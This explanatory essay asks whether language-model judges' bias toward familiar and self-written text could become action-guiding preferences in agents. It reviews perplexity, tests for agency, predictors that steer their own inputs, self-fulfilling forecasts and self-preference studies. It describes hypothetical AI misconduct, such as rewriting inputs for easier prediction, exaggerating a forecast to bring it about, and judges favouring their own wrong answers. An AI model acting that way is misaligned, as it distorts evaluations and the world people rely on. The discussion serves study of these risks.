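# Whether evaluative biases in predictors become action-guiding preferences in agents

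## What counts as a preference in a text predictor

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, and software generates writing by using those probabilities to pick one word after another. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated graders all use such models. When a model grades writing, it often gives higher marks to text to which it assigns a high probability. The question is whether this bias counts as a preference, and whether a model that can take actions would act on it.

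A model that compares pairs of student essays might tend to pick the more familiar one, even when human readers rate them equal. A model that runs the whole marking service, including the inbox, might rewrite the submission form so that only familiar-looking essays reach it. The first model only reacts to the essays it is given, while the second changes what it will read next, though an observer might say that both like familiar essays.

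The grader shows an *evaluative bias*, a systematic tilt in its verdicts that the quality of the texts does not explain. The inbox model may have an *action-guiding preference*, a disposition to choose actions because of their outcomes, but it could also have rewritten the form for an unrelated reason, such as to make it shorter. *Steering* is choosing actions by their effect on one's own later input.

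### Prediction and perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for". Its imagined model gives "all" a 0.44 probability of coming next, "the" 0.33, and every other token less. To generate text, the software draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase, and runs the network again on the longer phrase.

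The network learns its probabilities in pre-training, where it predicts each token of an enormous body of text and an algorithm adjusts its internal weights to make the correct token more likely. The text is fixed in advance, so this training may give the network no reason to influence the world. Pre-training produces a *base model*, which developers then train further on instructions with good answers, rankings of better and worse replies, and problems with checkable solutions. The resulting *post-trained model*, which the public uses as an assistant, still produces one token at a time.

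*Perplexity* measures how surprised a model is by a given text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives each token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Suppose a model reads the four tokens "the dog barked loudly" and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. The negative natural logs of these probabilities are 0.69, 2.08, 1.39 and 1.39, which average 1.39. The exponential of that average is the model's perplexity, which here is 4. This means that the model was on average as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. If the last word were "sideways" instead, and the model gave it a probability of 1/1024, the perplexity would rise from 4 to 16.

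Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so an essay with low perplexity under one model may have high perplexity under another. It is measured on text that already exists. A low value means that the model assigns high probability to the wording, but it does not establish whether the model would act to get more text like it.

### How a judge's verdict differs from an agent's action

A *judge* is a language model asked to score a text or pick the better of two. In the pairwise version, the prompt labels the texts A and B and the model answers with a letter, so its verdict is a next-token prediction. Jurafsky and Martin show the same method on a simpler task. They give a model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probability of "positive" with that of "negative".

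Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that most of the judges they could test favour low-perplexity text. They score essay A by dividing p(A), the probability that the judge answers "A", by p(A) + p(B). If a judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens, essay A scores 0.75. They then swap the essays and run the judge again, because models often favour one slot regardless of which essay is in it. If the same essay scores 0.5 in the other slot, its final score is the average, 0.625.

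An essay's perplexity is calculated from the probabilities of its own words, while the verdict comes from the probability of a single letter after the essay. Neither quantity mathematically determines the other. A judge could assign high probability to every word of a clichéd essay and also to an unfavorable verdict, since clichéd essays often receive one. A correlation between perplexity and verdict is therefore an empirical finding that needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that the judge enjoys familiar text, but it might instead mistake fluency for quality.

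An *agent* is a language model connected to a program that carries out the model's outputs as actions and returns the results as new input. Jurafsky and Martin describe a common design in which the model repeatedly writes a line of reasoning, writes an action, and receives an observation. In their example, the task is to find out what else can control the program that the Apple Remote was made for. The model writes an instruction to search for that program, "Front Row". The search tool finds no page with that title and returns a list of similar ones. After receiving the list, the model searches for "Front Row (software)" and gets its answer.

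Letting a model take actions is a small engineering change, since actions are just more tokens it can produce. It has a larger effect on the model's situation, because what the agent reads at each step now depends on what it did before. Ordinary text generation has a limited form of this dependence, since each token the model produces becomes part of its context, but nothing outside the model responds to those tokens. A model judging an essay normally stops after its verdict, so it never reads about the consequences, even if they matter a great deal to the essay's author.

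The loop makes steering possible, and that is all it does. A thermostat sits in a loop too.

### Four claims of increasing strength

At least two other claims lie between "this judge scores familiar essays too high" and "this model wants familiar essays." It helps to list all four from weakest to strongest.

1. **Tilted scores.** The model's verdicts favour some feature, such as familiarity, more than quality warrants.
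2. **Tilted choices.** The model favours that feature when the choice has consequences, for instance when it must then do the task it picked.
3. **Outcome-dependent choices.** The model picks an action because of what the action brings about, so its choice changes when someone reverses the link between action and outcome.
4. **Costly pursuit.** The model gives up something else that it otherwise goes after in order to reach the outcome, and does so across different contexts.

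To show that a predictor's scores are biased, a researcher has to compare them with an outside standard of quality, such as human verdicts or known correct answers, and swap the positions of the texts. A positive result doesn't show anything about what the predictor would choose. Similarly, an examiner may mark neat handwriting too generously without wanting to read more of it.

Tilted choices must have consequences for the model that makes them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered twenty models pairs of tasks or questions and had each model start work on the one it chose. They call the result a *revealed preference*, as opposed to a *stated preference*, where a model only reports what it would like. Their data also give a good reason not to infer a stronger kind of preference on this evidence alone. Several models strongly favoured whichever option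 appeared in a particular position. On the set of questions, six of the twenty did so strongly enough for the favoured position to win about three quarters or more of otherwise even contests. Wang and colleagues randomised the positions and removed the effect statistically, so it does not distort their rankings. But position, which had nothing to do with the consequences, still partly drove choices that determined the model's next task.

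The test for outcome-dependent choices has two separate origins, one of which is the formal study of agents. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) in a world where those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

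Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the ice can't be told apart from a mouse that always goes right, because both go right. If the ice becomes so slick that the mouse slides the wrong way with probability 0.75, the first mouse should go left, which keeps its chance of finding the cheese at 0.70. The second will still go right, and its chance will drop to 0.30.

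Psychologists developed much the same test by studying animal learning. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, they count an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to its causal link with its consequences and to the value of those consequences. *The three principles of action* describes the standard procedures with a rat that presses a lever for food. The experimenter can change the link, so that pressing now stops the food, or lower the food's value by letting the rat eat its fill. A rat acting from habit keeps pressing in either case. These two procedures correspond to two requirements that *GOALIATH* takes from the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson: evidence that the animal knows what its behaviour leads to, and evidence that it wants the result. A model that favours familiar text has no obvious counterpart to a full stomach, so a test of the model will have to rely mainly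 on reversing the link. If one button brings familiar essays and another brings strange ones, the experimenter swaps the buttons, makes sure the model has information about the swap, and watches whether it changes buttons to keep getting the same kind of essay.

Kenton and colleagues note that a thermostat fails this test because it does not adapt when someone rewires the heater to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. They draw the same conclusion about most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Once the weights are frozen, the policy generally fails on its own, and only the policy together with its training process passes. A language model in use also has frozen weights, but unlike a thermostat it can read a sentence saying that the buttons have changed places and adjust within the conversation, so it could pass without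 retraining. If it adjusts only after retraining, the sensitivity to outcomes lies in the training process, not in the deployed model.

Outcome-dependence can still be shallow. An agent instructed to collect familiar essays will choose whichever button delivers them, but will stop when the instructions change. The experimenter therefore has to attach a penalty to the outcome, such as a lower score on the assigned task, and find out how large it can get before the model gives up the outcome, then repeat this with other prompts and other kinds of work. The penalty must also matter to the model. Wang and colleagues used the number of tokens a model writes as a stand-in for effort, but they acknowledge that exertion in a model, if it exists, may work quite differently.

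An agent can have a stronger kind of preference without the weaker kinds. For example, it might go to great lengths to receive predictable messages and still grade essays fairly. This is another reason why a judge's bias, or lack of it, is weak evidence about steering.

### Definitions of preference and agency

Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose one thing over another. By this definition, a model has preferences if it consistently favors some options over others. The definition doesn't require models to have experiences or moral status, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether they do.

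*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on what kind of thing an AI assistant is, uses a more demanding notion. It roughly defines *agency* as preferring some future states to others, working out what one's actions would lead to, and acting to bring about the states one prefers. It adds that no well-established definition exists and that the concept may turn out to be a poor fit. Tilted choices would not meet this definition, which requires at least outcome-dependent choices because it refers to consequences. It also sets a condition on what happens inside the system, for which a record of choices can provide only indirect evidence. A model can therefore have preferences in the sense of *AI Revealed Preferences* but lack agency in the sense of *The Persona Selection Model*.

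Marks and colleagues also ask whose preference it would be. To predict stories and conversations well, a base model has to learn to simulate people with their own aims. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. David's behaviour is goal-directed, but nobody would conclude from it that the network wants a job. A character that a model can simulate in this way is a *persona*. On their account, the assistant that users talk to is also a persona, one that post-training has selected and refined.

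They leave open how far this account goes. At one end of the range they describe, the network is a neutral simulator and all the goals belong to the characters. At the other, the network has aims of its own and only plays the assistant. The model with the inbox should behave differently depending on where its preference comes from. If the assistant persona finds strange essays tiresome, the steering should fade when a prompt calls up a different character. If the network itself has a pull toward predictable text, that pull should show up whichever character it plays.

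### Whether acting as if is enough

Some philosophers hold that a model that reliably acts as if it prefers familiar essays does prefer them, and that there is no further fact to look for. This view is called *interpretationism*, and its best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a recent version by Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares interpretationism with *dispositionalism*, which identifies beliefs and desires with dispositions to act, and finds that the two agree on what matters. It gives the example of an agent whose many conversations over a day seem to have little in common until we attribute to it the goal of making a party happen.

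The argument is a strong answer to the objection that a language model is "only predicting tokens". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that physics could presumably predict human behaviour too, particle by particle. We still explain people by their beliefs and desires because that is a more efficient way to predict what they will do, including what they would do in other circumstances. Attributing desires to an apple doesn't help us predict it. If attributing desires to a language model does help, the fact that it works by predicting tokens doesn't rule out explaining it this way.

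But interpretationism does not justify inferring a preference for familiar essays from scores that favour them. "It wants to read familiar essays" and "it mistakes familiarity for quality" predict the same verdicts from the grader. Their predictions differ only when the model can affect what it reads, and differ more when someone swaps the buttons. Kenton and colleagues make a related complaint about definitions of agency that consider only what a system actually does, since these may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. An interpretationist who cares about behaviour in altered circumstances has good reason to ask for the reversal test, and probably also for a test of whether the model will give something up to read familiar essays.

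The disagreement between interpretationism and representationalism matters once a model passes every test. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) consider both views in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* and hold that beliefs and desires require both internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They found strong evidence that language models have such representations, but only suggestive evidence, much of it from games, that they have the dispositions. For them, the dispositions depend mainly on whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. Testing whether a model pursues a goal across contexts, even when it must give something up to do so, would measure something close to this.

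Their discussion also indicates what a "further fact" might look like in practice. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, then trained separate classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were wrong only 1.7% of the time. To check that a network uses such a representation, researchers can edit it and see whether the output changes to match. They could try the same on a model that steers its inputs, by looking for an internal estimate of how predictable the next message will be, altering it, and seeing whether the model presses a different button. A representationalist would want that result before attributing a desire to the model, while an interpretationist would attribute one based on the button presses alone.

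## The Predict-O-Matic: a predictor that could make its own task easier

In 2019 Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine that learns to predict whatever its users ask about. People begin to act on its forecasts, which changes the events being forecast, and the characters argue over what will happen next. An intern points out that several different forecasts might each come true once announced, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the machine gives. A mathematician answers that training only adjusts the output toward what past observations show it should have been, so the process might never reach a self-fulfilling forecast and could cycle forever. An economist compares the strategies inside the machine to traders in a prediction market. A trader profits by being right when the others are wrong, and can do this by causing an event that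 nobody else predicted.

Demski later wrote that none of the characters was meant to be right. But the story raises an important question about any trained predictor. The predictor can lower its error by predicting better or by making the world easier to predict, and the question is which of these its training rewards.

### Training on fixed text

In pre-training, a language model reads documents from a fixed collection D. Let θ stand for the network's weights, and let cₜ be the model's surprise at token t, the same negative log probability that perplexity averages. The loss is the total surprise, averaged over documents:

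L(θ) = average over D of Σ cₜ

The training algorithm lowers the loss by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and stepping the other way:

∇L(θ) = average over D of Σ ∇cₜ

Each term pushes the model to give more probability to the token that came next. The model's predictions don't affect later text, so no term covers such an effect. If the model gives a high probability to "sideways" and the document continues with "loudly", the next prediction is based on text that includes "loudly".

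Now suppose that the model writes some of the text itself, perhaps with a user or a website replying, and that the loss is its surprise at whatever text results. The documents now come from a distribution P(θ) that depends on the weights, and the gradient gains a second part:

J(θ) = average over P(θ) of Σ cₜ

∇J(θ) = average over P(θ) of [ Σ ∇cₜ + Σ ∇ln p(xₜ) × (cₜ + cₜ₊₁ + …) ]

Here p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to token xₜ, and the second sum runs over the tokens the model wrote. For each of these tokens, the sum multiplies the change to the model that would make the token more likely by the total surprise from that token onward. Training steps against the gradient, so a token becomes less likely if more surprise than usual follows it. A model trained this way would learn to write text that makes what follows easier to predict.

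A small example makes the difference concrete. Suppose that 60% of the stories in a collection begin with opening A and 40% with opening B, and that stories beginning with A are much harder to predict afterwards. In bits (surprise measured with logarithms to base 2), the costs are:

| | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Surprise at the opening | 0.74 bits | 1.32 bits |
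| Surprise afterwards | 3 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Total | 3.74 bits | 1.82 bits |

A calibrated predictor, one whose probabilities match the frequencies in the collection, writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its average total is 2.97 bits. A system that minimises its total surprise always takes B. (Software that always picks the likeliest next step would take A every time, so favouring familiar text step by step can lead away from text that is easy overall.)

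Pre-training does not reward the predictor for raising B's probability. If the predictor raised it to 0.9, 60% of the stories would still begin with A, and the average loss on the later text would still be 2 bits. The average loss on the opening would rise from 0.97 bits to 2.05, so training would push the probability back to 0.4.

The reversal test from the previous section distinguishes the two systems. If we swap the continuations so that A leads to the easy text, total surprise is 1.24 bits for A and 4.32 bits for B. A system that minimises total surprise should switch to A once its predictions account for the swap. The calibrated predictor keeps writing A 60% of the time because the frequency of the openings hasn't changed.

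### Myopia and what it leaves open

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call a predictor *myopic* if it makes each output the best available prediction, instead of choosing early outputs to make later predictions easier. They expect that a purely predictive model would never, for example, turn the world into a supercomputer to predict better, unless it was predicting an agent that would. The pseudonymous writer janus reaches a similar view by describing language models as simulators. The training objective scores each prediction directly, not by its effects, so the model doesn't develop a preference about which continuation happens.

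But "myopic" has several meanings, and only some apply to language models. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) distinguishes ignoring the future, optimising only the accuracy of the next prediction, and ignoring the consequences of one's own outputs. Language models don't ignore the future, since predicting a chess player's next move requires considering possible replies. Training also doesn't optimise only the next prediction. In a transformer, the standard design for these networks, later predictions can use internal results computed at earlier tokens. The gradient therefore reinforces early computation that improves later predictions, even if it makes the next one somewhat less accurate. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

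*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) found that a transformer trained on data built to reward preparing for later tokens can learn to do so, even when this makes its prediction of the current one worse. On natural language, the results mostly favoured a simpler explanation, that the features useful for predicting the current token are also the ones useful for later tokens. Preparation did matter more in larger models. This agrees with informal experiments described in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, in which blocking the gradient from later tokens hurt performance little at 117 million parameters and more as models grew toward 1.5 billion.

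Such preparation is different from steering. A comment under the same post illustrates the difference with a network that must predict the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89. Suppose the part that makes the second prediction is too weak to compute 89 unaided. The first part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. Training will not teach this trick, because the second part receives the true 55 from the data, whatever the first part wrote. The two parts can still share an internal representation that helps with both numbers. So the gradient can train the network to compute things internally for later use, but not to alter its *output* for later use. The post calls this *consequence-blindness*, and it is the sense of myopia that matters for steering.

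Janus accepts the usual reply that training incentives don't strictly determine what a network computes. Two networks could have equal loss on the collection even if one always ignores its own influence and the other would exploit any influence it had. As Hubinger and colleagues note, historical text contains no case where the model's prediction affected the outcome, and no case where it should have done so but didn't. The data therefore favour neither network, and which one training produces depends on how networks generalise. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) gives two reasons a pre-trained model might care about consequences. It might contain an optimiser with its own aims, or it might be imitating people in the data who weigh consequences. The post treats a failure that imitation can't explain as more worrying.

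If this reply is right, a model could prefer easy text. But the reply gives little reason to expect that preference in particular, because the same gap in the data also allows many other aims.

### When one forecast changes its own outcome

Myopia doesn't rule out the problem that worried Demski's intern, that a predictor could influence the events it forecasts. If a forecast affects its own outcome, a system can use that effect to make the forecast more accurate without looking ahead to any later prediction. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts a stock price for people who trade on its answer. A forecast of a decline could cause the sell-off that makes it correct. They worry that such a model would favour highly stable worlds, which are not generally good ones, since people are easier to predict when they are dead.

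In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study the incentives of a forecaster whose predictions can affect the outcome. A *proper scoring rule* gives honest forecasts the highest score on average, provided that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule is the log of the probability assigned to what happened, which is the language-model loss with its sign reversed. A forecast is a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after it is announced. The researchers prove that when forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point, even when only one fixed point exists.

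Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it announces probability p, the real probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This gives three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the log rule the 10% and 90% forecasts score equally well, with an average surprise of 0.47 bits, although the bank is probably safe after the first and probably ruined after the second. Announcing about 97% scores best, because it raises the real probability to about 94% and lowers the average surprise to 0.36 bits. A forecaster that maximised its score would therefore exaggerate the danger and help to bring it about.

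Suppose instead that the newspaper refits its forecast each month to the frequency of runs that the last forecast produced. If the first forecast is 50%, the next is 47.6%, and the series falls to 10% and stays there. If the first forecast is 70%, the series climbs to 90%. It doesn't move on to 97% in either case, although the score is better there. Oesterheld and colleagues show more generally that repeated refitting, and repeated gradient descent of a similar kind, lead to fixed points or close to them. The starting forecast and the readers' response determine where the forecaster ends up, and it never picks a forecast for its effect. The mathematician in the parable was describing roughly this kind of learner, though in this example it does settle on a forecast.

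### Training on text that earlier models influenced

Language models now write much of the text that their successors learn from, so the collection D is no longer independent of what models do. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* that this turns a passive predictor into something closer to an organism. They draw on *active inference*, a theory of the brain in which a creature reduces the mismatch between its predictions and its senses either by changing its predictions or by acting on the world. A language model already acts on the world, because its words end up in web pages and papers and influence how people speak. But it mostly lacks a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results, as Kulveit also concludes in *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023). More frequent retraining or live internet access would tighten the loop.

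Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of a model that finds an especially good way to explain a formula. Many people learn the explanation from the model and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model contains or discovers the computation that produced the explanation, that computation predicts the new text well, so training reinforces it. Kulveit and Hadshar call their forecasts about this speculative. They also say that none of it requires the model to want anything, and that "wanting" is a confusing way to describe a pair of feedback loops.

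When developers train a new model on text influenced by an old one, the new model's loss still treats that text as fixed, so its gradient still has no term for steering the text. Any drift must therefore come from what happens to the text between models. In a simplified case where each model learns only from its predecessor's stories, a model that uses opening A 60% of the time and opening B 40% of the time produces a collection with the same split, and its successor does the same. If readers repost stories with opening B 10% more often than those with A, the odds of B grow by a tenth with each generation, and B's share rises from 40% to about 63% after ten generations. If readers preferred A, the same process would shift the collection toward A, which is harder to predict. The drift comes from the readers' preferences, so it isn't evidence that the model prefers either opening.

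A recommender system that keeps learning from its own users has a much shorter feedback loop. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) points out that such a system can do better by predicting its users more accurately or by making them easier to predict. The developers intend only the first, but the performance measure rewards both. One remedy the paper proposes is rotating learners through different environments so that none can benefit from the long-run results of its own actions. Shortening the learner's horizon may not be enough, because according to *Testing for consequence-blindness*, some forms of Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from reward, can fail to be consequence-blind even when set to ignore all future reward.

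### Turning a predictor into an agent

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies what goes wrong when someone builds an agent by using a predictor to predict what a successful agent would do next. A model that predicts its training data perfectly can still make a poor agent, for two reasons.

A predictor can treat its own actions as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. Suppose a model learns from a trader who always knows whether a stock will rise. Every purchase in the data is followed by a profit, so the model predicts a profit even when it buys at random itself. Douglas and colleagues call this an *auto-suggestive delusion*. They suggest that a chatbot does something similar when it guesses that a paper's author is "Maxwell" and then treats the name in its own answer as a fact.

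They reproduced the effect with a padlock of fifteen switches. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, but it could not see five of the fifteen settings, which changed from game to game. Once it had flipped those five switches, it was far too confident that the lock would open. Training it further on its own attempts, with failures labelled as failures, cut the measure of this overconfidence from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of codes it solved rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

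The other problem, *predictor-policy incoherence*, concerns the agent's own future moves. Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a three-round game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the later picks, and every other sequence loses. Suppose the model was trained on games in which players chose at random. A quarter of all games start with a heart and win, while an eighth consist of three diamonds, so the model correctly predicts that a winner starts with a heart with probability 2/3. Using this prediction to choose its own first move is a mistake, because if the model started with a diamond, it would go on to play diamonds and win every time. The prediction is based on random players, who would probably pick a heart after starting with a diamond and lose.

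Retraining the model on its own winning games fixes this. In the first set of games, the model starts with a diamond 1/3 of the time and always wins from there, and starts with a heart 2/3 of the time and wins half of those. The wins are evenly split, so the next model starts with a diamond half the time. Later models do so 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9 of the time. Douglas and colleagues prove that for finite games of this type, if the original players sometimes try every move, repeated retraining on successful games converges to an optimal policy. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score when moving first from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a draw as half a win. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily during retraining, which is consistent with the theorem because it only describes the limit.

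So retraining a predictor on its own outputs can produce a system that chooses actions suited to an outcome, provided someone selects which outputs to keep. The selection determines which outcome the actions suit. Douglas and colleagues kept the wins, whereas keeping only the stories that turned out easy to predict would teach a model to start with opening B. Reinforcement learning, which developers use in post-training, also adds the steering term that pre-training lacks, but the term uses a reward instead of surprise, and developers seldom reward predictability.

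Incoherence also makes it harder to detect steering in models without such training. A model asked to act like an agent that seeks predictable text might pass over a plan that needs several good moves in a row, because it expects an average agent to make the later moves. It would then look indifferent to predictability in a long task, so a single choice between two openings would be a fairer test.

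## Judges that favour familiar and self-generated text

Pre-training does little to make a language model seek out predictable text, but many models rate such text more highly when they act as judges. Many also rate their own writing generously. Since 2024, researchers have debated how large these biases are, whether one explains the other, and how often a judge is right when it picks its own answer.

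*Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared human scores with those of two judges, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Both judges overrated sentences they considered probable and underrated improbable ones. In one illustration, a judge scoring how completely a sentence reports some data gives 3 out of 5 to a correct sentence with unusual wording and 5 out of 5 to one with likelier wording. A few months later, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) found the same tendency in judges of summaries and called it "familiarity bias" in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*.

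### Perplexity as the cause of self-preference

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that self-preference is familiarity bias under another name, since a model's own writing is familiar to it. They used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models in the data then judged the same pairs. For pairs that included one of the judge's own answers, the researchers calculated

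bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

A judge that always agrees with the human voters scores 0, and so does one that picks at random. A judge that always picks its own output scores 1.

GPT-4 had the highest bias score of the eight, at 0.520. When people preferred its answer, it agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (0.945), but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (0.425). The score is the difference between these two rates. In one of the disagreements, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer began by explaining that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

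The formula can produce a positive score for an unbiased judge. Suppose that a model's answer is better in 90% of pairs, and that the voters and the judge each pick the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently and regardless of who wrote it. When people vote for the model's answer, the judge agrees 89% of the time. When they vote against it, the judge agrees only 50% of the time, because half of those votes are mistakes. The formula therefore gives this judge a bias of 0.39. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs used to calculate its score of 0.520, so some of that score could arise in the same way. For a weak model whose answers are better in only 10% of pairs, the formula gives −0.39, which may be why some of the weaker judges had slightly negative scores.

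To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers in a pair and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and people picked answer A. Four of the six judges leaned toward the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included their own writing. All six also had lower average perplexity on their own answers than on those of other models. A judge that favours low-perplexity text whoever wrote it will therefore favour its own text without having to identify it.

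But the researchers could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they measured the largest bias on GPT-4 and its proposed cause on six other judges. A follow-up with newer Llama models found the same preference for low-perplexity answers, but could not measure the models' self-preference because the data had no human votes on their answers. One of the original judges, oasst-pythia-12b, fits the explanation badly. It favoured familiar text more than people did, yet its self-preference score was slightly negative.

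### Self-recognition as the cause

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) suggest in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that a judge may favour its own text because it recognises it. They count a model as recognising its own text if it can tell that text apart from other text, whether or not it has any concept of itself.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model was then shown pairs of summaries, one of which was its own, and was asked either which was better or which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. It also favoured them more than their quality seemed to justify, since human annotators preferred them to GPT-3.5's only 57% of the time and to Llama 2's only 63% of the time.

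The researchers next used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, which raised accuracy above 90%. Self-preference rose too, and the two scores, plotted for all the trained versions, lay close to a straight line. As a control, the researchers trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and their scores fell on the same line.

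The line is good evidence that the two abilities are correlated, but a common cause could produce the correlation. Both questions present the same two summaries and require the same kind of answer, so a feature that makes one summary stand out to the model, such as low perplexity, could affect both answers. Panickssery and colleagues say their experiments support the causal claim but do not fully validate it. Recognition also failed when GPT-4 saw one summary at a time. On average, it gave a probability of about 4% to having written its own summaries and about 20% to having written Llama 2's.

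They also told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found a similar effect in later judges. They gave their own work an average score of 5.16 when a label correctly attributed it to them, and 4.60 when a label attributed it to another model. The wording was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the label rather than from familiar wording. When the work was unlabelled, the judges' preference for their own was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for quality and for how strict each judge was.

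Labels don't always have this effect. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that telling judges who wrote the answers to medical questions made self-preference about 8% weaker. If these judges were trying to promote their own work, knowing which answers were theirs should have helped. The judges also favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own. They couldn't have recognised those answers as their own, which suggests that the preference comes from something the family shares, such as style or beliefs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a similar earlier finding, that judges favour models that behave like them.

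### How much self-preference is deserved

A strong model often writes the better answer, so a judge that prefers its own answer may be correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, all with answers that a computer can check. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

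Models that were better at the tasks picked their own answers more often, and were more often right to do so. In maths pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was right in 96.57% of its votes for itself. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still voted for itself 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

These numbers are compatible because the model was seldom wrong. Imagine 1,000 pairs in which its answer is correct 960 times and wrong 40 times. If it picks its own answer in 930 of the first group and 34 of the second, then 96.5% of the answers of its own that it picks are correct, although it also picks 85% of its wrong ones. Overall self-preference is therefore a poor measure of bias in a strong model. Chen and colleagues count self-preference as harmful only when the model's answer is wrong. Stronger models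 had fewer chances to show harmful self-preference because they gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they tended to pick their own answer more often than weaker models did.

### A judge's own mistakes and other models' mistakes

A judge could mark 86% of its own mistakes as correct even if it ignored authorship. A pupil who believes that 7 × 8 = 54 will mark 54 as correct in anyone's homework. To tell whether the judge favours its own answers or just shares the mistakes in them, we need to compare how it marks its own mistakes with how it marks the same kind of mistakes by others.

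Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, ran this comparison. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer. The judge voted between the two, and then voted between the same reference answer and a worse answer by a different model. The measure is the difference between the votes:

excess = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

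For example, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers to maths problems 54.1% of the time in their reproduction. It voted for other models' wrong answers 34.1% of the time, so the excess was 20 points. Results varied widely between judges and tasks:

| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths problems | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
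| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths problems | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple choice | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended instructions | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
| GPT-4 | XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

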